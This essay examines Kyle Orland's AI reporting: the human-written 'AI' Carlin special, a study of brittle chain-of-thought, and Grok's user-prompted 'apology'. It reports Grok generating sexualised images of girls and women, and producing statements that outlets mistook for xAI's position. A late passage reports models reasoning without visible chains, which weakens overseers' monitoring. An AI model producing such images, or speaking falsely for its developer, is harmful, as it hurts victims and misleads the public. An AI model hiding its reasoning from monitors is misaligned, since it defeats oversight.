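# Kyle Orland on AI "reasoning" and human-like language for machines

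## Who Kyle Orland is, and the comedy special said to be written by AI

Kyle Orland is a journalist who covers video games, and sometimes artificial intelligence, for Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast. He has been its senior gaming editor since 2012. According to a biography on the readers' site BookWyrm, he writes mainly about the business, technology and culture behind games, and he holds degrees in journalism and computer science from the University of Maryland. StoryBundle, which sells e-book bundles, traces his career to a Super Mario fan site he built at 14 on his parents' AOL web space. His books include *Wii for Dummies* and *The Game Beat*, which is about journalists who cover the game industry.

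Orland wrote about AI as a sideline to his games coverage. By his own account, Benj Edwards started the site's AI beat and was its senior AI reporter until 2026. The two shared a byline on at least one AI story, a February 2026 article about an AI agent. Maggie Harrison Dupré covered the article's retraction for the news site Futurism in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

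These stories can be read as the work of a sceptic about language. On that reading, Orland distrusts words like "thinks", "knows" and "apologises" when people apply them to machines, puts them in scare quotes to avoid vouching for them, and picks out studies in which AI fails. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 test this reading: a comedy special, a study of the intermediate steps that chatbots write out, an "apology" by the chatbot Grok, and a study of people's trust in AI answers, which belongs with the retracted article.

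This account relies on the headlines of Orland's articles, what other writers quote or report from them, and the studies they covered, because the full text of the articles was not available. The headlines show what Ars Technica printed, but editors write the headlines at many publications, so the wording may not be Orland's. Quotations in other outlets give Orland's own words, but only the passages those writers chose to quote.

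### What "reasoning" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. To make one, developers run huge amounts of writing through a network of simple processing units. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units to improve the network's predictions of the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on LLMs.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, such as the sub-sums in a word problem. The industry uses "reasoning model" for an LLM that developers have trained to write such a chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that these models have made particular gains in mathematics, coding and science, and attributes those gains to the extra computing power used to generate intermediate steps.

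The experts put 'reasoning systems' in quotation marks there, but they do the same with 'deep learning' and 'weight' just to introduce them as technical terms. Quotation marks alone therefore don't establish distrust, which is a problem when so much of the evidence about a journalist consists of headlines.

The word "reasoning" can refer to a result, correctly answering questions that people have to reason about, or to a process, a particular way of arriving at the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) complain that developers advertise "reasoning" scores which in practice count correct final answers. A system can produce those answers without reasoning. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A system that has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can retrieve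 it, and a person who has never seen the phrase can hardly work it out. Another question asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the answer.

They define reasoning as a search. A first operation turns an input *x* into an intermediate state, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*). The next operation is chosen based on that state, giving *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and the search continues until a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1 shows that the goal has been reached. A fixed sequence of fifty operations would not meet the definition, because both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the results so far.

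The same question can require reasoning from one model but not from another. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem may take an actual search for the first model, but may be closer to muscle memory for the second.

By Nwadike and colleagues' process definition, a model with a chain of thought could reason in the full sense, so the definition doesn't automatically support sceptics. A single pass through an LLM's network has a fixed depth, so it can't run longer when a problem is harder. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit, since each new step can build on the text already there. Researchers would still have to check whether a model reasons in this sense on a given problem.

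Other researchers think the word "reasoning" misleads even so. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the definitions in key papers of the field don't fit how language models are built. In Højer's view, a model maps a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities, with no guarantee of logical consistency. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling a model's intermediate text a "reasoning trace" or a "thinking trace" encourages users to treat it as showing how the model got its answer. They consider the metaphor dangerous. The experiments in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly suggest that the intermediate text can improve performance without meaning what a reader would take it to mean.

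These critics can accept every score in mathematics and coding and still hold that "reasoning" is the wrong name for what produced them. A journalist who puts the word in quotation marks may doubt the scores, doubt that the process is reasoning, or just not want to take sides.

### The "George Carlin" special

Orland's doubts in January 2024 concerned something more down to earth, namely who had written an hour of jokes.

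On 9 January the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, a stand-up routine imitating the voice of George Carlin, the American comedian who died in 2008. The hosts, the actor Will Sasso and the writer Chad Kultgen, credited it to "Dudesy", an AI that supposedly wrote and controlled their show and had access to their emails, text messages and browsing histories. At the start, a voice calling itself Dudesy claimed to have "listened to all of George Carlin's material". Carlin's daughter Kelly condemned the video, and on 25 January his estate sued.

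Many people believed that an AI had written the special. Fortune (2024) reported on 11 January that artificial intelligence had generated the impersonation, though it wrote that the AI "purportedly" directed the podcast. Eight months earlier, the Canadian business outlet BIV had profiled the show in *Meet ‘Dudesy’* (2023), where Sasso insisted that the AI "is not fake" and cited a non-disclosure agreement as the reason for not explaining more. Kultgen credited the AI with "an understanding of what friendship is". BIV also consulted outside specialists from a company that builds AI software for businesses. The company's chief executive expected that people managed and curated parts of the show, but found it "very easy to believe" that AI generated the entire script of every episode.

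Orland did not find it easy to believe. For the article he consulted Simon Willison, an independent researcher who writes a widely read blog about LLMs. The fullest independent account of the case against Dudesy comes from Willison (2024), in *Did an AI write that hour-long “George Carlin” special?*, a blog entry that takes its title from Orland's headline. (The headline continues: "I'm not convinced.")

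Part of the case rested on chronology, since Dudesy had been running on the same premise since early 2022 and, in Willison's judgement, no LLM of that time could produce a well-crafted joke. In a passage preserved in Popular Science's *Humans actually wrote that fake George Carlin ‘AI’ standup routine*, Orland recalled that the best publicly available AI in March 2022 was a version of GPT-3 that "utterly failed at many simple tasks", and that GPT-3 could not produce rhyming poetry until an update months later.

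The chronology counts against the Dudesy of 2022 but not against the special, because much better models existed by January 2024 and a show that began as an act could have switched to a real AI. But if the AI of the first episodes couldn't have existed as the hosts described it, their account of the AI of episode 87 is not very credible. Orland also noted that the hosts occasionally hinted that Dudesy might be a comedic bit, according to *George Carlin's estate sues over AI comedy special*, a news story in the ABA Journal.

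Willison also found the routine's structure well beyond anything that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had produced. That was an experienced user's impression, not a test, and quality is an unreliable guide to authorship. Another sceptic, the commentator Ed Zitron, took the same jokes as a sign that AI was involved. In *Empty Laughter*, Zitron doubted most of what the hosts claimed and suspected that a person was writing or heavily editing the scripts. But Zitron found the Carlin material so hollow, and so plentiful, that it seemed generative AI must have contributed. Zitron guessed that somebody had fed transcripts of Carlin's work to a model and then edited the output.

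The best evidence came from Kultgen, who explained in a 16 January episode about the reactions to the special how "anyone" could have made it with existing technology. Main Sequence, Ltd.'s *Complaint for Damages* (2024), the Carlin estate's lawsuit, quotes his explanation, in which a human writes a brand-new script and then uploads it to an AI voice generator. Kultgen phrased this as a hypothetical, but he was one of the two people in a position to know. Willison likened it to O. J. Simpson's "if I did it" and thought it a much more likely account of how the special came about.

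Going by Willison's comments to Orland, either the podcasters had trained a model that wrote better jokes than any other AI researcher's, or they were still doing their bit from 2022. Willison thought the real story was the audience, which was "ready to believe that AI can do things, even if it can't". The specialists BIV consulted in 2023 suggest that some people who knew about the technology shared this readiness.

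The confirmation came within a day or so of the lawsuit, when Danielle Del, a spokeswoman for Sasso, told the *New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that the special was "completely written by Chad Kultgen". PC Gamer's *George Carlin's estate sues over ghoulish AI routine* quotes those words in full. The production still used an AI voice generator to voice Kultgen's script, according to Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement*.

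The estate's lawyer, Josh Schiller, did not take the statement on trust and expected documents and depositions to settle the matter. He had some reason for caution, because the suit accused the podcasters of copying Carlin's routines to train an AI, and a human author would help their defence. The parties settled out of court by early April 2024, so the statement was never tested at trial. But it matches what Kultgen had described nine days before the estate sued, so it is hard to dismiss as a story invented for the defence, and Orland's doubt was almost certainly right.

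Orland's doubt was about whether an AI had written the special, and someone can share it without any view on whether machines reason. The estate's lawyers treat the two questions separately. In their complaint they suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI did create the special, and they still object to describing it with a mental word, writing that AI models "do not 'listen'" but apply algorithms to data. PC Gamer had raised a similar objection when the special came out, criticizing the hosts' habit of talking about Dudesy as a living thing with independent thought. In the passages that other outlets quote or report from Orland's article, he argues about dates, capabilities and the hosts' hints, and doesn't discuss the vocabulary.

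Orland's headline has quotation marks around "George Carlin", who was not actually Carlin, but not around the verb in "Did an AI write". A later Ars Technica headline, which the blog post *Following lawsuit, rep admits “AI” George Carlin was human-written* reuses as its title, has them around "AI". These scare quotes mark a false label. The blogger also concluded that a machine-written special was not technically possible. That doesn't follow, because Kultgen's authorship of this routine doesn't show what a model could have written.

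Willison's verdict on GPT-4 reflects the models of January 2024, as does Orland's argument to the extent that it relied on what models could not yet do. If a podcast released the same hour of comedy today under the same claim, a sceptic would have to argue from the abilities of today's models, and might well fail. Højer's objection would still apply to models that wrote better jokes, because it concerns how a model produces its text.

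## The "brittle mirage" study and the word "reasoning"

On 11 August 2025, Ars Technica published an article by Orland whose headline called LLMs' "simulated reasoning" abilities a "brittle mirage". Both phrases are in quotation marks in the headline. The article was about reasoning itself, whereas the Carlin article had been about who wrote some jokes.

Orland puts both "brittle mirage" and "simulated reasoning" in quotation marks, but only the first phrase comes from the study he was covering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses "brittle mirage" in its abstract and discussion but never uses "simulated reasoning". Its closest wording is a description of LLMs as "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text", in a summary of earlier research. Orland's quotation marks around "simulated reasoning" therefore either introduce a term or distance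 him from it.

The word "simulated" already creates some distance from "reasoning", but it leaves open whether simulated reasoning is reasoning. Some simulations produce the real result, as simulated addition does, while others, such as a simulated flight, do not. Zhao and colleagues are blunter. They describe the "reasoning" that a chain of thought produces as superficial and use scare quotes of their own, so they keep at least as much distance from the word as the headline does.

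### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues work at Arizona State University, as does Kambhampati, who had no part in this paper. They open with an example in which they asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the United States was established in a leap year or a normal year. Gemini wrote that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, then concluded that the country was therefore established in a normal year. They hypothesize that a chain of thought reproduces patterns of steps from the training data and works only as far as a new problem resembles the training examples. Researchers call problems that don't resemble those examples "out of distribution".

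This is hard to check on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what text it learned from. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew every example the models had seen. The task applies two operations to four-letter strings, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. A rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. A shift moves every letter one position along the string, and the letter that falls off the end goes to the other end. A typical problem is a string and two operations to perform in order, and the chain of thought is the string after the first operation.

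In one example, a model had to rotate the string AAAB and then shift it. Rotating gives NNNO, and shifting that gives ONNN. The model, which had seen only problems in which the shift came first, wrote BAAA as its intermediate step and then ONNN as its answer. The intermediate step was wrong because the model shifted first, but the answer was still right because these two operations give the same result in either order.

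The opposite also happened. Another model's training covered every pair of operations except two rotations in a row. Asked to rotate AAAD twice, it correctly wrote NNNQ, but then shifted the letters instead of rotating them again, producing NNQN instead of AAAD. In its training data, a shift always followed an initial rotation, and the model seems to have learned that pattern.

| Pairs of operations in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
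|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 100% |
| The three other pairs | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| The three other pairs | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Both operations, in one order | Both operations, in the other order | 0% | 100% |

Even the 0.01% success rate is probably luck. Zhao and colleagues point out that a string like ANAN comes out the same whether the model rotates or shifts it. Twenty-six strings have that pattern, about 0.006% of the total, which is enough to account for all the models' success on those two tests.

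Changes of length were just as damaging. A model trained only on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and tended to lengthen or shorten its chain to match the familiar length. Models trained on two-step problems failed on problems with one step or three. They also failed on letters they had never seen, and on familiar letters in unfamiliar combinations. New letters are an unfair test of rotation, since a model can't work out an unknown symbol's place in the alphabet from the symbol itself. But the models also failed with new letters on shifts, which only rearrange the symbols.

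The tests of format are less convincing. Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the problems, or deleted or replaced existing ones. Insertions hurt performance a lot, while deletions had little effect. Nearly all the damage came from changes to the letters and the operation codes. Replacing a letter in the string removes information the model needs for the answer, so it changes more than the format.

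Further training on a few examples of the new kind quickly fixed many of the failures. For unseen operations, a share of about 0.015% was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen, but it can also be read as evidence against their argument. If the share refers to the full set of strings, it comes to about 70 examples, and a model that can handle hundreds of thousands of other strings after training on 70 has learned something more general than a list of answers.

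The paper also contains theorems, which add less than the experiments do. The main one says that

test error ≤ training error + Λ·Δ + a term that shrinks as the training sample grows,

where Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems and Λ is a constant. This is a ceiling on the error. A ceiling that rises with Δ allows more mistakes on unfamiliar problems but doesn't require any. A second theorem has accuracy falling exponentially as problems become more novel, but its proof assumes from the start that each novel ingredient multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one.

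### How far the objections reach

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the study, Sean Goedecke accepts that a toy model is an interesting way to study something like reasoning but rejects the conclusion about whether models "really" reason.

Part of the complaint is that the letter task isn't a reasoning task. Reasoning means choosing between several options, and models trained for it keep changing direction, with phrases like "wait, what if we tried". Rotating and shifting letters is computation by a set procedure, so there is no wrong approach to abandon. The definition by Nwadike and colleagues also excludes the task, because it rules out fixed sequences of operations. Even a perfect score on the task wouldn't show that a model can reason.

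That is a good objection to the word "reasoning" in the paper's conclusion, but the failure still matters. Somebody who can't carry out two familiar operations in an unfamiliar combination will have trouble with any longer argument that needs them. Goedecke also argued that reasoning probably requires human language, but later narrowed the claim to reasoning models as developers now build them. The narrower claim is easier to defend, though the 2026 evidence below casts some doubt on it too.

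The model's small size is a bigger problem for the study. Goedecke says it has about 600,000 parameters, or adjustable connection strengths. Going by the dimensions in the paper's appendix, only about 50,000 of them belong to the four layers that do the processing, and most of the others convert the vocabulary into numbers and back. Goedecke doubts that the results would carry over to models with one, ten or a hundred billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tried other model sizes and got closely matching results, but that experiment measured how readily a model learns a new pair of operations from extra examples, not whether a larger model could have recombined familiar operations without such examples.

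Experiments on larger models have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) tested a model with 7 billion parameters after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The model often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but struggled with problems that combined them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, and it fully solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had never practised together. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new idea. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports weak transfer from basic skills to tasks that need an operation the model hasn't learned.

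So Goedecke was right that larger models don't generally show the near-total failure to recombine known operations. Some still have trouble with combinations, and new operations remain difficult even after a several-thousandfold increase in size. Even these larger models are small compared with commercial ones.

Goedecke's remaining objection is that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people. Humans also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field, so the "principled reasoner" of the paper doesn't exist. This works against the paper's broad contrast between models and human thinking. It works less well against the letter task, since a person who can rotate a string once can surely rotate it twice. (That person would also bring years of schooling to the task, whereas the toy model had seen nothing but letter strings.)

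The study gives only limited support to a headline about "LLMs" in general. It shows that a model can write a correct step and then a wrong answer, or a wrong step and then a correct answer, and that learning to write chains of thought doesn't by itself give a model a general procedure. These findings are relevant to any system that shows its working. But the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ChatGPT or Claude, because the model in the experiments was small and hadn't learned from human language.

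Zhao and colleagues, not Ars Technica, generalised from that model to LLMs. They put "LLMs" in their title and assert, without testing it, that their principles extend to large models. The headline reports their claim faithfully. It has quotation marks around "simulated reasoning" and "brittle mirage" but not around "LLMs", the weakest part of the claim, so the scepticism about vocabulary did not catch the shaky inference about scale.

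### What changed in 2026

Such models have since solved some mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, though a reader of that headline in 2025 might have expected them to fail.

Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid is polynomial in *n*, but the proofs establish that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's lower bound grows roughly like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)), which is faster than any polynomial but slower than a true exponential. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Complexity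 theorists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

The models can't have copied a proof that didn't exist. A defender of Zhao and colleagues could reply that the ingredients existed, and both proofs do end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But if "close to the training data" covers the solution to a problem that specialists had failed to solve for over four decades, the hypothesis no longer predicts failure on any particular problem. The researchers could say in advance which letter-string problems were unfamiliar, but nobody has a comparable measure for a frontier model.

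Lean certifies that the steps in a finished proof follow from one another, however the model came up with them. The checker thus provides the guarantee of consistency that Højer found missing in language models. But a certified proof can still be hard for people to understand. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October, hardly any of which a human had yet understood. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, called a central construction in its proof "some alien craziness".

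Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects evidence that much of the text a model writes on the way to an answer may not produce the answer. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that 30–60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

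Kambhampati's working explanation is that the model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In this view, the intermediate text is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words matter little as long as they help you recall the right thing. The dots fit this explanation, but they also fit a duller one, that extra tokens give a network more room to compute. And if 30–60% of the steps do almost nothing, the other 40–70% do something, so these results don't show that written steps in general have no effect.

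Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. In May 2026 one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private. Bubeck's claim is therefore hard to check, and critics have to rely on experiments with smaller, open models that may not represent the best ones.

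More recently, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought when the underlying model is better at predicting text. Both organisations worry about this because overseers read the chains to catch misbehaviour.

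This supports Kambhampati's warning against treating the written text as a record of how the model got its answer. But it also means a critic can't dismiss a model's abilities by showing that its chain of thought is unfaithful, because some of the work happens inside the network without being written out. To learn whether that work is reasoning in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to find intermediate results inside the network, alter them, and see whether the next operation changes.

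On current evidence, "brittle" poorly describes the best models' mathematical ability, but "mirage" may still be accurate for the steps they write out.

### Orland's habit or Ars Technica's?

The headlines on Benj Edwards's 2025 articles also used "simulated reasoning" and put "reason" in quotation marks. AI was Edwards's beat, so the wording looks more like the publication's habit than Orland's own. An editor may have written both reporters' headlines, or one reporter may have picked up the phrase from the other.

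Edwards's own writing shows a more selective caution. In August 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, he called LLMs "intelligence without agency" and described their output as a voice "emanating from no one at all". He used the word "intelligence" without qualification and objected only to the idea of a person behind it. In February 2023 he had called it deeply manipulative to give people the impression that Microsoft's Bing Chat had human feelings, but in the same remarks he called the chatbot a "superhuman liar", a term that normally implies an intent to deceive. Writers can be strict about one mental word and relaxed about another, which is a reason not to infer a writer's whole outlook from the quotation marks around "reasoning".

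Quotation marks around "reasoning" also appear outside Ars Technica. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, writes of developers forcing the models to "reason" over time. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* covers the same Arizona State study as Ars Technica and is no less sceptical, but its title omits the quotation marks and expresses the doubt through the verb. Quanta Magazine's essayist recalls that air quotes around "reasoning" were more common in 2024, and felt the need to apologise for using them in 2026.

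The best case for keeping the scare quotes is also in the essay. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", such as naming part of a program UNDERSTAND and then forgetting that the name proves nothing. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Newspapers can't use a label like G0034, and scare quotes are the nearest alternative. The essayist still expects to drop them in time, since nobody puts quotation marks around the "horse" in horsepower. But that comparison assumes readers know there is no horse, and researchers still disagree about what underlies a model's "reasoning".

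## Grok's "apology" and who answers for a chatbot

On 2 January 2026, Ars Technica ran an article by Orland with a headline stating that Grok can't really "apologize". This was more direct than the site's earlier use of quotation marks around "reasoning", which had left open whether the word fits.

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on Musk's social network, X, can call on it in public, and it replies publicly. All users got its image generation and editing features in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Some users soon had Grok make sexualised images of women and children.

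### Remorse and defiance on request

On 28 December, at a user's request, Grok posted a sexualised image of two young girls. The London Economic reports that someone then asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and next asked about the legal consequences of such a picture. Grok summarised US federal law and its penalties. The same person then had Grok write a "heartfelt apology note". The note began "Dear Community", expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter.

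Other users asked for different versions. In Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, Mike Masnick reproduces a second letter to the community, which Grok produced when asked for "a defiant non-apology". It dismissed the image as "just pixels", suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off, and closed with "Unapologetically, Grok". Several users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

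A company makes a statement when someone with the authority to speak for it decides what to say. A real statement from xAI would have depended on what people there thought about the image, but these notes depended on what the user requested. Any user could get remorse or defiance from Grok by asking for it, so readers can't learn xAI's position from either note. The contradiction alone doesn't prove that neither note came from xAI, since companies sometimes contradict themselves.

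The remorseful note contained some facts. Grok had posted the image, and the note's remarks about the girls' ages and US law echo answers the same user had just prompted. But nothing in the exchange supports the line about a review at xAI, which is the kind of sentence apologies usually contain.

Another reply to a user, on Friday 2 January, was easier to mistake for a statement from the company: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) opens by saying that Grok "is searching for solutions" and then quotes this reply.

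Reporters also had a precedent for a real apology. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI posted a long apology on X and blamed a faulty update, according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. The official Grok account posted the company's statements about that episode, according to The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*. So the same account can publish both company statements and whatever a stranger asks for. To tell them apart, a reporter has to check whether the post answers a prompt, or ask xAI.

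Reuters did ask xAI about the reports of sexualised images of children. The answer was "Legacy Media Lies", which xAI sends automatically to journalists.

### How other outlets worded it

Parker Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) collected the coverage. Reuters had "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images" in its headline. CNBC wrote that the chatbot "blamed" lapses in safeguards and that Grok "said" it was urgently fixing the issue. Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes". Engadget wrote that the incident had prompted an "apology" from the bot itself, with the word in scare quotes.

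So Orland wasn't the only journalist to put the word in quotation marks. But Engadget still wrote that the bot issued something, so a reader who misses the quotation marks will get the same idea as a reader of Newsweek. Orland's headline is a denial even without the quotation marks.

Some outlets did mention the prompt, but lower down. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* notes in its second paragraph that a user had asked for the apology. The headline of The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* presents the chatbot's text as an admission by the company X, although the article reports that a user demanded it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used* wrongly reports that "the people behind the chatbox" had issued an apology.

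Reuters changed its approach within a day or so. CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) preserves the original version, and its first sentence also relies on what Grok "said". The replacement, Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), doesn't use the chatbot's statement. Its reporters interviewed a woman whose photograph users had altered, counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis, and found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with requests for revealing edits. They also quoted the xAI auto-reply. The second version is much better journalism, mostly because of the new reporting, which also led to the change of verb.

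Ars Technica's record is less clear. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, lists it with The Hill, Newsweek and the Guardian among the outlets that quoted Grok as apologising, but doesn't cite the article. If Lorenz is right, Orland's headline conflicted with wording elsewhere on the site. The objection would then look more like Orland's own than it does from the "simulated reasoning" headlines. But Lorenz's description could also fit an article that quoted the note in order to dismiss it.

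### The accountability argument

Molloy mainly objects that "Grok says" leads readers to believe somebody at xAI has identified the problem and is dealing with it. Nobody at xAI had told Reuters anything of the kind. If the press prints generated text where a company's answer would normally go, the company seems to have answered, and its executives avoid questions about how they designed the product. Masnick similarly points out that there was no evidence that Musk or xAI thought anything had failed. Five days after the supposed fix, a Wired review still found Grok publishing at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

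The first half of this argument is solid, since IBTimes UK drew the false conclusion that Molloy feared. The second half, that such headlines reduce the pressure on the company, is harder to show. Molloy writes that they create a world in which Musk and his executives "face no scrutiny whatsoever", but French ministers reported X to prosecutors on the day of the first Reuters headline, and India's IT ministry also wrote to X. NPR's Huo Jingnan reported that by mid-January X had announced it would bar users from tagging Grok to make sexually explicit public images of real people. The headlines misinformed readers about what xAI had said, but it is uncertain whether they spared the company any pressure.

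Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters who asked for comment, were brushed off and had only the chatbot's reply to print. Molloy would have made the brush-off the story, under a headline such as "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Reporters could also base the headline on officials' reactions, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) did on 2 January.

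The company's later statements show that Grok's note revealed little about its position. In early January a spokesperson for X promised action against users who prompted Grok to make illegal content. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate such material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin. Grok's note cited a "failure in safeguards", an explanation that Virginia rejects and the company has never given so plainly.

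Molloy also writes that Grok is not a sentient entity capable of speech acts or remorse, and Masnick adds that it has no sense of what is happening. They may well be right, but the accountability argument doesn't depend on that. Even if Grok were conscious and truly sorry, its note wouldn't commit xAI to anything, just as a remorseful moderator couldn't promise new safeguards on the company's behalf without permission.

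A machine without feelings can also deliver a company statement. "Legacy Media Lies" came from a machine with no feelings about the press, and Molloy rightly treats it as the company's response, because people at xAI chose the words and set the system to send them. A text is a company statement when someone with authority endorses it, so a reader who thinks that machines might be conscious can still accept all of the complaint about Reuters.

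Orland's headline could mean that Grok lacks the awareness to apologise, or that a chatbot can't apologise for a company without its authorisation. "Can't" suggests an inability in Grok itself, which is closer to the first reading, but it doesn't rule out the second.

### How far to avoid human words

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen would object to many more words than "apologise". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they object to saying that a system thinks, ignores something or makes mistakes. They also object to verbs of communication such as "told" and "lied", which imply that the chatbot understood the exchange and meant to take part in it. A sentence like "the model creates realistic video" presents the software as the one acting and leaves out the people who built it and the people using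 it.

They advise describing what people use a system to do, and specifying the input and output where possible. They would call a model "good for" a task rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests a skill. They concede that this will feel awkward at first. To show that wording matters, they cite research in which people associated more competence with "artificial intelligence" than with labels such as "decision support systems". The research supports choosing the label carefully, but it doesn't show that every verb on their list misleads people. For example, hardly anyone who reads that a program "ignored" a command concludes that it could have paid attention.

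The habit is widespread among specialists too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it in the abstracts of computer science papers. Their method hides the name of the technology in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

*A* = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ],

which is above zero when a human pronoun is likelier than "it". In "Grok apologised", for example, "she" fits the gap fairly naturally. In "the team installed Grok", "it" is the more obvious choice. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above zero.

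Among 158,847 abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The upward trend is a safer finding than the levels, because the axis on the paper's chart of the 2023–24 data stops at 30%, below the figures in the text. A single sentence is also enough for an abstract to count, and the score reflects which pronoun sounds natural rather than what the researchers believe.

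Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to abolish such language. They credit human analogies with helping researchers develop useful techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, and ask for other ways of thinking alongside them. One metaphor they favour is role-play, in which a model plays a part that the context calls for. This is still a human comparison, but it describes the Grok episode well, because one prompt called for a remorseful character and the other for a rude one.

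The case for mental words comes from an older tradition, which Jessica Hullman (2026) discusses in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1983 that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is justified when it lets us say something we couldn't say as conveniently in other words. People who say that the dog wants to go out are predicting what it will do if someone opens the door, without committing themselves to a theory of canine consciousness.

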